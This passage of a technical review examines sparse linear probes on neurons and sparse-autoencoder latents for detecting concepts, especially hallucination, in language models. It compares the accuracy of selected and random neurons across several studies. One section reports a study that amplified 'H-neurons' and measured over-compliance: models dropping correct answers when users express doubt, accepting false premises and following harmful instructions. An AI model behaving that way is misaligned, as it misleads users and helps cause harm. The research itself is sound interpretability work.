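The eight-neuron biomedical probe that Cavus and colleagues fitted to Gemma 3 4B provides a rough check of the theory. Under Wainwright's formula, finding eight relevant features among that model's neurons takes about 213 examples, far fewer than the 2,000 questions the probe started from. If the idealised conditions held and only those eight neurons mattered, refitting on resampled data should have selected nearly the same neurons each time, but the average overlap was 0.69. Correlated neurons could explain this, as could relevant neurons with weights too small to select reliably. Many more than eight neurons may also matter, and under the formula 2,000 examples are enough to find only up to about 75.

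## Can a small set of neurons detect a concept?

A single neuron is enough to identify some concepts, such as French text or code written in Go, and the sum of a few can identify a compound word. Hallucination is a harder case. Probes on a few selected neurons detect it much better than chance, but probes on random neurons also do well when they use enough of them. The selected neurons are therefore probably only some of the many that carry the signal.

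Gurnee and colleagues began this line of work by testing more than 100 yes-or-no features in seven Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupation. For each layer, they trained k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k non-zero weights, and measured how F1 changed with k.

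### Choosing k neurons

An L1 penalty controls the number of neurons only indirectly, through λ. A k-sparse probe fixes the number in advance, so the researcher needs a way to choose which k neurons to use. One layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which makes about 10²⁹ possible sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues describe six ways to choose:

- **Mean difference** keeps the k neurons whose average activations differ most between the classes.
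- **The F-statistic** divides the variance between the classes by the variance within them.
- **Mutual information** measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and can pick up relations that leave the averages equal.
- **L1 coefficients** come from an L1 logistic regression on all the candidates. The k largest absolute weights determine the choice.
- **Adaptive thresholding** fits a probe with an elastic-net penalty, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits on those, and repeats with fewer neurons each time.
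- **Optimal sparse probing** looks for the set of k neurons with the lowest possible training loss.

Whichever method they used, they then fitted a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons.

Optimal sparse probing is an exact method. It uses a cutting-plane algorithm by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, which can find the best set without trying them all. The probe is a support vector machine (a linear classifier that tries to keep the two classes apart by a margin) with an L2 penalty. Mark each neuron with 1 if it is in the set and 0 if not. Fitting the probe on one set also yields a linear function of these marks that gives a lower bound on the training loss of every other set. The search then runs as follows:

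1. Fit the probe on any k neurons, and record its loss and its lower bound.
2. Score every possible set by the highest of the bounds recorded so far, and find the set with the lowest score. An integer-programming solver can do this without listing all the sets.
3. Fit the probe on that set, and record its loss and its bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the lowest score equals the lowest loss recorded. No other set can then do better.

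The guarantee applies to only one strength of the L2 penalty, often set high to speed up the search. Gurnee and colleagues also limited the search to the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached. The other methods chose from the top 1,024 by the same measure. These cutoffs would usually have excluded from every method's candidates a neuron that has no mean difference of its own and only cancels noise in another.

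The table gives F1 on held-out text at the best layer in each case, averaged over models and features. A probe that labelled everything positive would score 0.33 on a feature present in a fifth of the examples.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
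| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

The comparison leaves out adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues used for larger values of k. The choice among the other methods matters little. L1 coefficients do worst at k = 1 and best at k = 8, probably because they take correlations between neurons into account. The eight neurons with the largest mean differences may largely duplicate one another, and the L1 penalty discourages giving weight to duplicates. Accounting for correlations is a disadvantage at k = 1, since the neuron with the largest weight in a joint fit may not be the best detector on its own.

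These results don't directly apply when only a few labels are available. The researchers aimed for 2,000 positive and 8,000 negative sequences for each compound word. With that many, the standard error of a mean difference is 0.025 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for 25 answers per class. With those 50 labels, both a ranking by mean difference and the L1 fit would be far noisier.

### What the selected neurons respond to

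Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a particular language by averaging each neuron's activation over a passage and training one-neuron probes on the averages. An average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded activations token by token. The neurons they found were active on nearly all tokens in the right context and on few others. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

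However, the French neuron also responded to French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons were inactive in comments. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons each represent a single concept but stress that this is hard to prove. Proving it for the French neuron would require defining exactly what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

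They also tested whether the models use these neurons, by setting one to zero throughout a text and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one raised the loss by only 0.2%. So a neuron can be an excellent detector even when the model hardly depends on it, perhaps because other neurons carry much of the same information.

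For each of 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that almost perfectly separated the compound from phrases containing only one of its two words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The probes were so accurate partly because the negative examples were narrowly chosen.

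Adding up the activations of a few neurons can give a clean detector for a phrase like "social security", even if the neurons also respond to unrelated phrases. All of them respond to "social security", while an unrelated phrase usually activates only some of them, so the sum is highest for "social security". Compound words suit this method because two of them can't end at the same position in a text.

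The text that activates a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what the neuron detects. In 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects a fragment of German. It is safer to look at the average activation for every token in the vocabulary, and at examples from the whole range of activation. Gurnee and colleagues checked the vocabulary averages for neurons that seemed to detect types of athlete. Most turned out to respond to a sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

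Precision and recall can also help correct the description of a neuron. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. One such neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. For example, one neuron responded to most verbs but not to passive ones.

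When one neuron detects a concept poorly but several together detect it well, the concept may be in superposition, or it may be a composition of simpler concepts that each have their own neuron. "Athlete" could be the union of neurons for separate sports, which is easy to check because only one of them should be active for a given athlete. "Living female soccer player" could be the intersection of neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Checking which neurons are active at the same time can't distinguish this intersection from superposition, because the neurons would be active together in both cases.

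If the concept is a composition, a person can understand the detector by describing each neuron, but if the neurons are in superposition, only their sum has a simple description.

Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature. Programming languages and facts about people became detectable from fewer neurons as the models grew, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. The largest model surveyed had 6.9 billion parameters, so the results don't show which effect dominates in today's largest models.

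### Selected neurons and random ones

One of the failures in Gurnee and colleagues' survey was the search for a neuron that separates true from false completions of factual sentences. Small sets of neurons also performed poorly. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Their filter normally kept only 1,024, so accuracy might have improved further with more. They doubt that the probe detected falsehood itself and suggest that it picked up a reaction to unexpected text.

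Lee and colleagues found a similar result for hallucination in the study that compared LDA with other probes. They fitted an L1 logistic regression at each layer, ranked the inputs by absolute weight, and trained a new L2 probe on the highest-ranked inputs. The table gives the average AUROC across three models and three datasets.

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 3,584 or 4,096, with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
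| About 800, the L1 probe itself | 0.942 |
| Top 200 | 0.933 |
| Top 100 | 0.919 |
| Top 50 | 0.896 |
| 100 at random | 0.840 |

A probe using the 50 best inputs keeps 88% of the full probe's advantage over guessing, but one using 100 random inputs keeps 75%. The probe on random inputs does about as well as the mean-difference probe that uses every input, which scored 0.834.

The selection was also unstable. Of the 20 highest-ranked inputs, only four appeared in the top 20 of all five cross-validation folds. Chance alone would produce practically none, so the ranking is not random. Four is roughly the number expected if each input on one list had an independent two-in-three chance of appearing on each of the others. That rate is low, given that any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples.

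A shortage of labels also can't fully explain why the lists vary, since n ranged from slightly below d to more than four times d. With 50 labels, the lists would probably vary more.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of "hallucination neurons" carries the signal. But they use "neurons" to mean residual-stream coordinates. A direction that is not aligned with those axes has components along many coordinates, and a random hundred of them will capture a good part of it. The experiment is good evidence that a short list of coordinates describes the signal poorly, but it does not show whether a small set of feed-forward neurons could do better.

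Studies of actual neurons also find that random sets do well, mostly when the sets are large. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tried to predict hallucination from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They ranked neurons by how much a measure of their activity differed between the classes, weighted by each neuron's effect on the residual stream. They selected neurons using 8,000 factual prompts, then trained new probes on the same neurons for two other question sets. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a probe with as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates did about as well as a probe on the residual stream. Random sets of similar size were also competitive, and selection helped mainly when the sets were very small.

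*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for grammatical errors. About 10 neurons (0.01% of the total) chosen with an L1 penalty worked well. Random sets also carried a real signal, but the advantage of selection grew as the sets became smaller. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison also showed a larger advantage for smaller sets. Choosing neurons by mean difference beat random choice by 0.26 in F1 with one neuron and by 0.14 with eight.

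Choosing the right neurons therefore matters most when the list is short enough for people to read. But the success of random sets means that many other neurons carry some of the same information, so a short list does not show everywhere the model represents the concept. To find neurons that duplicate the selected ones, Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and probing again.

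### Hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues make the strongest claim for a small set. They report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, which they call H-neurons, can predict whether it is hallucinating. Their labelled data came from the trivia questions described earlier, 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.

They first measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output at each token:

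c_j = |z_j| · ‖v_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here z_j is the neuron's activation, v_j is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and h is the total output of the feed-forward block. A very active neuron gets a low score if it has little effect on the output. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the actual answer, and Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's score separately over those tokens and over the rest of the response.

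Each response thus gave two feature vectors, about 4,000 in all. Only the answer tokens of hallucinated responses counted as positive. The negatives were the answer tokens of correct responses and the non-answer tokens of all responses, which makes the probe less likely to select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. (The paper's formula for the labels swaps correct and hallucinated answers, contradicting its text.) An L1-penalised logistic regression then selected from all the neurons in the model at once. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 115 features per training vector, which is well within the few-label regime despite the 2,000 labelled responses.

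The H-neurons are those with positive weights. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on trivia with the H-neurons suppressed. The second term discourages the selection of neurons that the model needs for other things, so the list of H-neurons does not depend on detection alone.

The researchers tested the probes on single responses to new questions, half of them correct and half hallucinated. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for a random set of the same number of neurons in brackets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about things the researchers made up.

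| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
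| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons (H-neurons) beat the random ones in 23 of 24 comparisons, and by an average of 16 points on TriviaQA. The exception is the 8-billion-parameter Llama tested on invented things, where the H-neurons did worse than guessing.

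This is good evidence that a very small set of neurons can detect hallucination to a useful degree. The evidence that the signal is concentrated in that set is weaker, because the paper doesn't compare the sparse probe with a dense probe on all the neurons, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost by using so few. The two training classes also consist of different questions, so the probe could select neurons that respond to unfamiliar topics along with any that respond to false answers.

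The percentages correspond to about 9 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 35 in Gemma 3 4B and 160 in Mistral 7B. Studying 160 neurons closely would take a person much more work than studying nine. The count also depends on the procedure. Cavus and colleagues, who adapted the method with a fixed penalty, selected only nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B for the same trivia dataset, counting both positive and negative weights. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.811.

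### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Gao and colleagues also claim that H-neurons influence what the model does. They multiplied the activations of these neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running, and measured four kinds of what they call over-compliance:

- answering a question that has a false premise
- accepting false information given in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user expresses doubt
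- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, but not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubting user first rose and then fell.

Lee and colleagues argue that this is compatible with their finding that the signal is widely spread. Causal selection picks neurons that change the model's behaviour when someone alters them, while discriminative selection picks neurons that help a probe separate two classes. A small group of neurons could cause hallucinations, and many later neurons could merely reflect that group's activity, but a probe could use any of them.

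The distinction is sound, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because Gao and colleagues also selected their neurons mainly by discrimination, with an L1 probe, and intervened on them afterwards. The gap between "less than 0.1%" and "about 5%" comes largely from different denominators, since 5% of the coordinates in one layer is about 200 and Mistral 7B has about 160 H-neurons. The studies also used different features and different text. Lee and colleagues had models read prepared answers, whereas Gao and colleagues used answers that the models wrote themselves. The source of the answers can matter a lot, since in a pilot by Lee and colleagues the mean-difference direction from prepared answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on a model's own answers.

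The causal evidence is also incomplete. The four tests measure compliance, and a model that complies more does not necessarily make more factual errors. In the test with false information in the prompt, the benchmark even marks the "compliant" answer as correct. Gao and colleagues also report no control that scales randomly chosen neurons by the same factors.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested the effect on factual errors directly. They selected H-neurons separately for six kinds of task, including trivia, law and code, and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. In three models, with 200 held-out questions per task, setting the neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1. Neither effect was statistically significant. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons mark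 hallucination but are not enough to control it, at least in sets this small.

Cavus and colleagues found a significant effect, but it is hard to interpret as control over hallucination. Suppressing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered the share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. If those neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0%. In MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, suppression lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points and doubling lowered it by 1.9. A drop under both interventions looks more like mild damage to the model. However, the researchers intervened on every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that are more active in correct answers, which complicates the interpretation.

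They report that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce the effect. But they list values of 0.482 and 0.504 for the random neurons, which appear to be accuracies after the same treatment. If so, random neurons account for more than half of the drop in Gemma, and in MedGemma they changed accuracy twice as much as the selected ones did, in the opposite direction.

Gurnee and colleagues had a similar failure with simpler facts. They found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing individual ones had little effect on how well the model answered questions about those facts. These neurons may only respond to a fact the model has already computed, or other neurons may compensate for the one removed.

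A small set of coordinates can work well for some tasks, even without a privileged basis, that is, when the model's architecture gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to match concepts. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained probes to recognise AI-written text from 9,216 residual-stream coordinates of BERT, an older language model. For each of six text generators, an L1 penalty repeatedly selected the same coordinates, numbering 45 to 62 depending on the generator. Probes on those coordinates alone reached 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for probes on all of them.

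Blicharz and Grunwald then took the coordinates selected in each training run and replaced their values in human-written texts with values from AI-written ones. This changed a dense probe's classification in 1 to 8% of cases, about 10 to 16 times as often as replacing random coordinates did. When they instead set the selected coordinates to their averages, the dense probe stayed about as accurate as before. These results describe how the dense probe uses its inputs and don't show how BERT processes text. They also depend on the thousands of other coordinates that the dense probe uses. A sparse probe limited to the selected coordinates would give every text the same score if those coordinates were set to their averages.

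## Do sparse autoencoder latents make better features for a sparse probe?

Probes on SAE latents have not been more accurate than ordinary probes, even with very few labels. In the largest comparison, which covers 113 datasets and training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, adding latent probes to five standard methods brought no average improvement at any of these sizes. Later experiments suggest that current autoencoders learn poor dictionaries, so better ones might still help. The clearest advantage of learned features is that they match specific phrases far more often than neurons do, which makes them easier to interpret.

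### Why latents might need fewer labels

Superposition spreads a concept over many neurons or coordinates, so an L1 probe has to select many of them to detect the concept well. Researchers train SAEs to undo this by giving each concept its own latent. If that worked perfectly, a hallucination detector might need two latents instead of a hundred coordinates. By Wainwright's formula, that would cut the number of examples needed from about 1,760 to about 45, even with 32,768 latents to choose from.

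A probe on SAE latents would also have less to learn from the 50 labelled answers. It would only have to choose among directions the SAE has already learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text, whereas a dense probe has to learn its direction from the labelled answers.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. They usually contain less, because the decoder can't rebuild the activation vector exactly. With enough labels, some classifier on the activations, possibly a nonlinear one, will always do at least as well as the best classifier on the latents. Latents should therefore help mainly when labels are scarce or unreliable, and Kantamneni and colleagues designed their tests around such conditions.

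### Building a probe on latents

Most of their probes used layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that family of models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every training text and keep the activation vector xᵢ at the last token.
2. Pass each vector through the SAE's encoder to get its latents f(xᵢ).
3. For each latent, compute its average activation in the positive examples and in the negative ones, and take the absolute difference.
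4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
5. Fit an L1 logistic regression to those k latents, trying ten penalty strengths and choosing one on validation data.

Kantamneni and colleagues set k to 16 for probes that a person could read and to 128 for better accuracy. They used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, which makes six SAE probes per dataset.

Most of the sparsity comes from step 4, which keeps only 16 of 131,000 latents before the L1 penalty is applied. The penalty can then only shorten that list. Like the mean-difference ranking of neurons, this filter misses latents that only cancel noise and can pick near-duplicates.

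Unlike nearest shrunken centroids, the filter doesn't divide the difference by the latent's standard deviation, so it favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent has an activation of 10 in three of the 25 hallucinated answers and is off everywhere else. Another has an activation of 1 in all 25 hallucinated answers and is off in all the sound ones. The differences are 1.2 and 1.0, so with k = 1 the procedure would keep the first latent, which has an AUROC of 0.56, and discard the second, which has an AUROC of 1.

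A small training set also limits which latents the procedure can select. In one of the autoencoders with 131,000 latents, about 193 are active at a time, so 50 answers can activate at most about 9,650 different latents, and the filter removes the rest.

### Performance with 2 to 1,024 examples

The 113 datasets all have yes-or-no labels. Some of the tasks are easy, such as telling whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Each test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

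Five methods on the raw activations served as baselines:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the directions of largest variance (principal components)
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues used a "quiver of arrows" test, which simulates someone choosing a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. The difference is the change in test AUROC from making SAE probes available. They chose methods on validation data because comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test set would favour whichever side had more entries.

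With 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC, because some of those 14 did worse on the test set than the baselines they replaced.

To see what happens when labelled examples are scarce, the researchers repeated the test at 20 training sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 1,024 examples. They found no meaningful average improvement at any size. They chose among methods and settings differently depending on the number of examples, which affects how to read the result.

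| Training examples | Basis for choosing methods and settings |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4–12 | Cross-validation, leaving out two examples at a time |
| 13–128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | A held-out fifth of the examples |

With the smallest training sets, many methods reached a perfect validation score, so the scores barely distinguished them, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The procedure therefore used SAE probes most often at these sizes, which is also where latents should help most if the argument for them is right. The lack of improvement there is good evidence against the argument, at least for these autoencoders.

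Choosing between an SAE probe and a baseline is still difficult with the 50 labelled answers in the running example. Six-fold cross-validation leaves eight or nine answers in each fold. A fold with four answers of each class has only 16 positive-negative pairs, so its AUROC can change only in steps of about 0.06. SAE probes did beat the baselines on some datasets, but someone with 50 labels would have little chance of knowing in advance which ones.

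Including six SAE probes in the test could also put them at a disadvantage, because each is another chance for an SAE probe to do well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

Someone who wants a readable detector might accept a slightly lower AUROC to get a list of 16 latents. But among probes on latents too, the more readable ones tended to be less accurate. Accuracy rose with k on almost every dataset, and autoencoders with more latents active at once made better probes than sparser ones. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

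### Imbalance, wrong labels and shifted text

Kantamneni and colleagues tested three other conditions in which latents might have helped.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | No average improvement |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | Worse than logistic regression on average |
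| Distribution shift | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the class imbalance tests, the test sets had the same share of positives as the training sets. The selection procedure chose SAE probes more often when the imbalance was extreme, but this did not raise the average.

With label noise, validation labels are as unreliable as training labels, so they would be a poor guide to the best method. The researchers instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe won on many individual datasets but performed poorly as the noise increased, even though a probe with few inputs might be expected to be less able to fit wrong labels.

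The distribution-shift test also compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe. For three of the eight datasets, the researchers translated the test texts into another language. For three others, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two used existing, more extreme versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. The researchers trained each probe on ordinary examples and tested it on 300 shifted ones.

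An SAE probe can only combine latents that the autoencoder happened to learn, whereas a dense probe can learn any direction the labels support. If a latent responds to only part of a concept, a probe that relies on it misses the rest too. For example, the best latent for "living room" did not respond to the phrase in French.

The results for scarcity, imbalance and noise also held on Llama 3.1 8B, with a Llama Scope autoencoder of about 128,000 latents. SAE probes had a larger advantage on a few Llama datasets than on any Gemma dataset, but the average did not improve. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the distribution-shift test on Llama.

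### Using more than the last token

A probe that reads only the last token may miss a property that appears in the middle of a text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on a dataset about biological weapons. They used max-pooling for both, taking the highest value of each latent or raw activation coordinate over all the tokens.

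This comparison favours latents. A high value on an SAE latent usually means a certain kind of content appeared somewhere in the text. The maximum of a residual-stream coordinate is much less informative, because the coordinate is an arbitrary axis that mixes many concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline, in which the probe learns which tokens to look at. If x_t is the activation vector at token t, the score is

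Σ_t a_t(v·x_t), with a_t = exp(q·x_t)/Σ_u exp(q·x_u)

The attention probe uses a vector q to determine how much attention each token gets and a vector v to score the tokens. On a random sample of 60 datasets, SAE probes on the last token beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%. When both SAE probes and baselines could choose between last-token and pooled probes, and the baselines included the attention probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage of latents therefore came from using the whole text.

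In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about latents, finding that max-pooled SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations. They worked at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o and an autoencoder of about 512,000 latents. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, identifying wrong answers to trivia questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

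Two details limit what this means for short, readable probes. The raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum over tokens, so part of the difference may again come from pooling. The SAE probes also worked best with about 1,000 latents, too many for a person to check one by one. Switching between L1 and L2 penalties did not noticeably change performance.

Tillman and Mossing got better results, especially with few labels, from prompted probing, which doesn't need an autoencoder. They appended a question to the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and told the model to answer yes or no. They then trained a dense probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. The model has probably computed much of the answer by that point, so the probe doesn't have to learn what violence is from the labels.

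Prompted probes clearly outperformed unprompted ones, especially when training data were limited or when the test passages differed from the training passages, for example in language. Reading the model's own answer was a reasonable alternative that needs no labels, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

The main drawback of a prompted probe is that the model has to process the text again, whereas an unprompted probe reuses activations the model computed while writing its answer. Placing the question after the passage reduces the extra computation when there are several things to detect, because a single pass over the passage can serve all the questions.

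For someone who has 50 labels and cares only about accuracy, prompted probing looks like a better first choice than latents. It provides no list of features to inspect, though. A reader can tell from the question in the prompt what the detector is supposed to look for, but the probe's weights may still pick up something else that correlates with the labels.

### Poor dictionaries

If the model represents concepts as directions, the failure of SAE probes could mean that current autoencoders don't find those directions. This is hard to check on a real model because nobody has a list of its true concepts. So in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known concept directions in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 concepts were active at once. Some tended to occur together, and others formed hierarchies, the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog".

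Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents and used each latent alone to predict whether its closest-matching concept was active. The best kind reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent concepts. The data were constructed so that every concept is a direction, so they attribute the SAEs' lower score to the design and training of the SAEs.

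The gap seems less important when labels are scarce. The logistic regressions learned each concept from labels, but the autoencoder was trained without any, so someone using it would need labels only to find the right latent. An F1 of 0.88 would be good for a detector built from 50 examples.

The more serious problem is that many concepts have no latent. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts can't have one of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the dictionary too small on purpose, because they expect a real model to have more concepts than any autoencoder has latents. When a dictionary is too small, training also favours mixing correlated concepts in one latent, since this lowers the reconstruction error.

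SAEs are least likely to recover rare concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, on artificial data containing 3,200 concepts. When some concepts were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent.

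This is a particular problem for few-label detectors, because the behaviours they target are often rare in the autoencoder's training text too. The autoencoder's unlabelled data may therefore help least with behaviours that have few labelled examples.

### Sparse coding without an encoder

An SAE makes two approximations. It learns a dictionary, and it also learns an encoder that guesses in a single step which dictionary entries are active. Classical sparse coding replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every activation vector x:

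minimise ½‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ over h

Here W is the dictionary and h is the list of latent activations. This is a lasso, with the activation vector in place of the labels and the dictionary entries in place of the features. The soft-thresholding updates described earlier can solve it, but they have to run again for every new activation vector.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe on sparse latents could succeed where a linear probe on the activations fails. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a rule that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations. In their example, there are a million concepts and 100 are active at once. Ignoring constants, a nonlinear method such as sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, while linear probes need about 20,000. The 8-billion-parameter Llama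 has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for sparse coding but not for linear probes by this estimate.

In their experiments on artificial data, the test set contained combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. A probe can do well in training by detecting a second concept that always accompanies the relevant one, but it then fails when the two no longer occur together. Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a learned dictionary, its accuracy was 0.92, against 0.83 for a linear probe, with up to 500 concepts, but it was less accurate than the probe with several thousand.

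Barin-Pacela and colleagues also kept the SAEs' learned dictionaries and replaced only the encoders with sparse coding. This barely improved recovery of the concepts, because many of the directions in the dictionaries were wrong. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main bottleneck, which agrees with the other results on artificial data.

The gain over ordinary probes was small on real activations. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight text-classification datasets, with three training runs each.

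| Model | Sparse coding | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

Sparse coding beat the raw activations by 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia, this is about the same as the reported uncertainty in the raw-activation score (0.16). On Gemma, sparse coding beat the raw activations on six of the eight datasets, but its lead over the SAE was clearer, averaging 1.2 points and holding on all eight.

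The test texts resembled the training texts, so these experiments do not show whether sparse coding works better on new combinations of concepts in real language. The probes also used all the latents (16,384 for Gemma), so the results provide little evidence about probes that use only a few. Still, they show that the choice of autoencoder accounts for some of the accuracy that SAE probes lose.

### Random dictionaries and massive activations

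Korznikov and colleagues asked how much an SAE's probing performance depends on what it has learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. One version had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, which largely fixed the texts that would activate each latent. A third let the decoder directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

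They then chose the single best latent for each concept, such as a person's profession or a text's language. In the main comparison, accuracy was 0.69 for the restricted SAEs, 0.72 for fully trained ones and 0.50 for guessing. In one setting, the version with a random decoder matched the fully trained SAE at 0.70, and the version with a random encoder reached 0.65. Automated descriptions were almost as accurate for the restricted SAEs' latents (0.87) as for the fully trained SAEs' latents (0.90).

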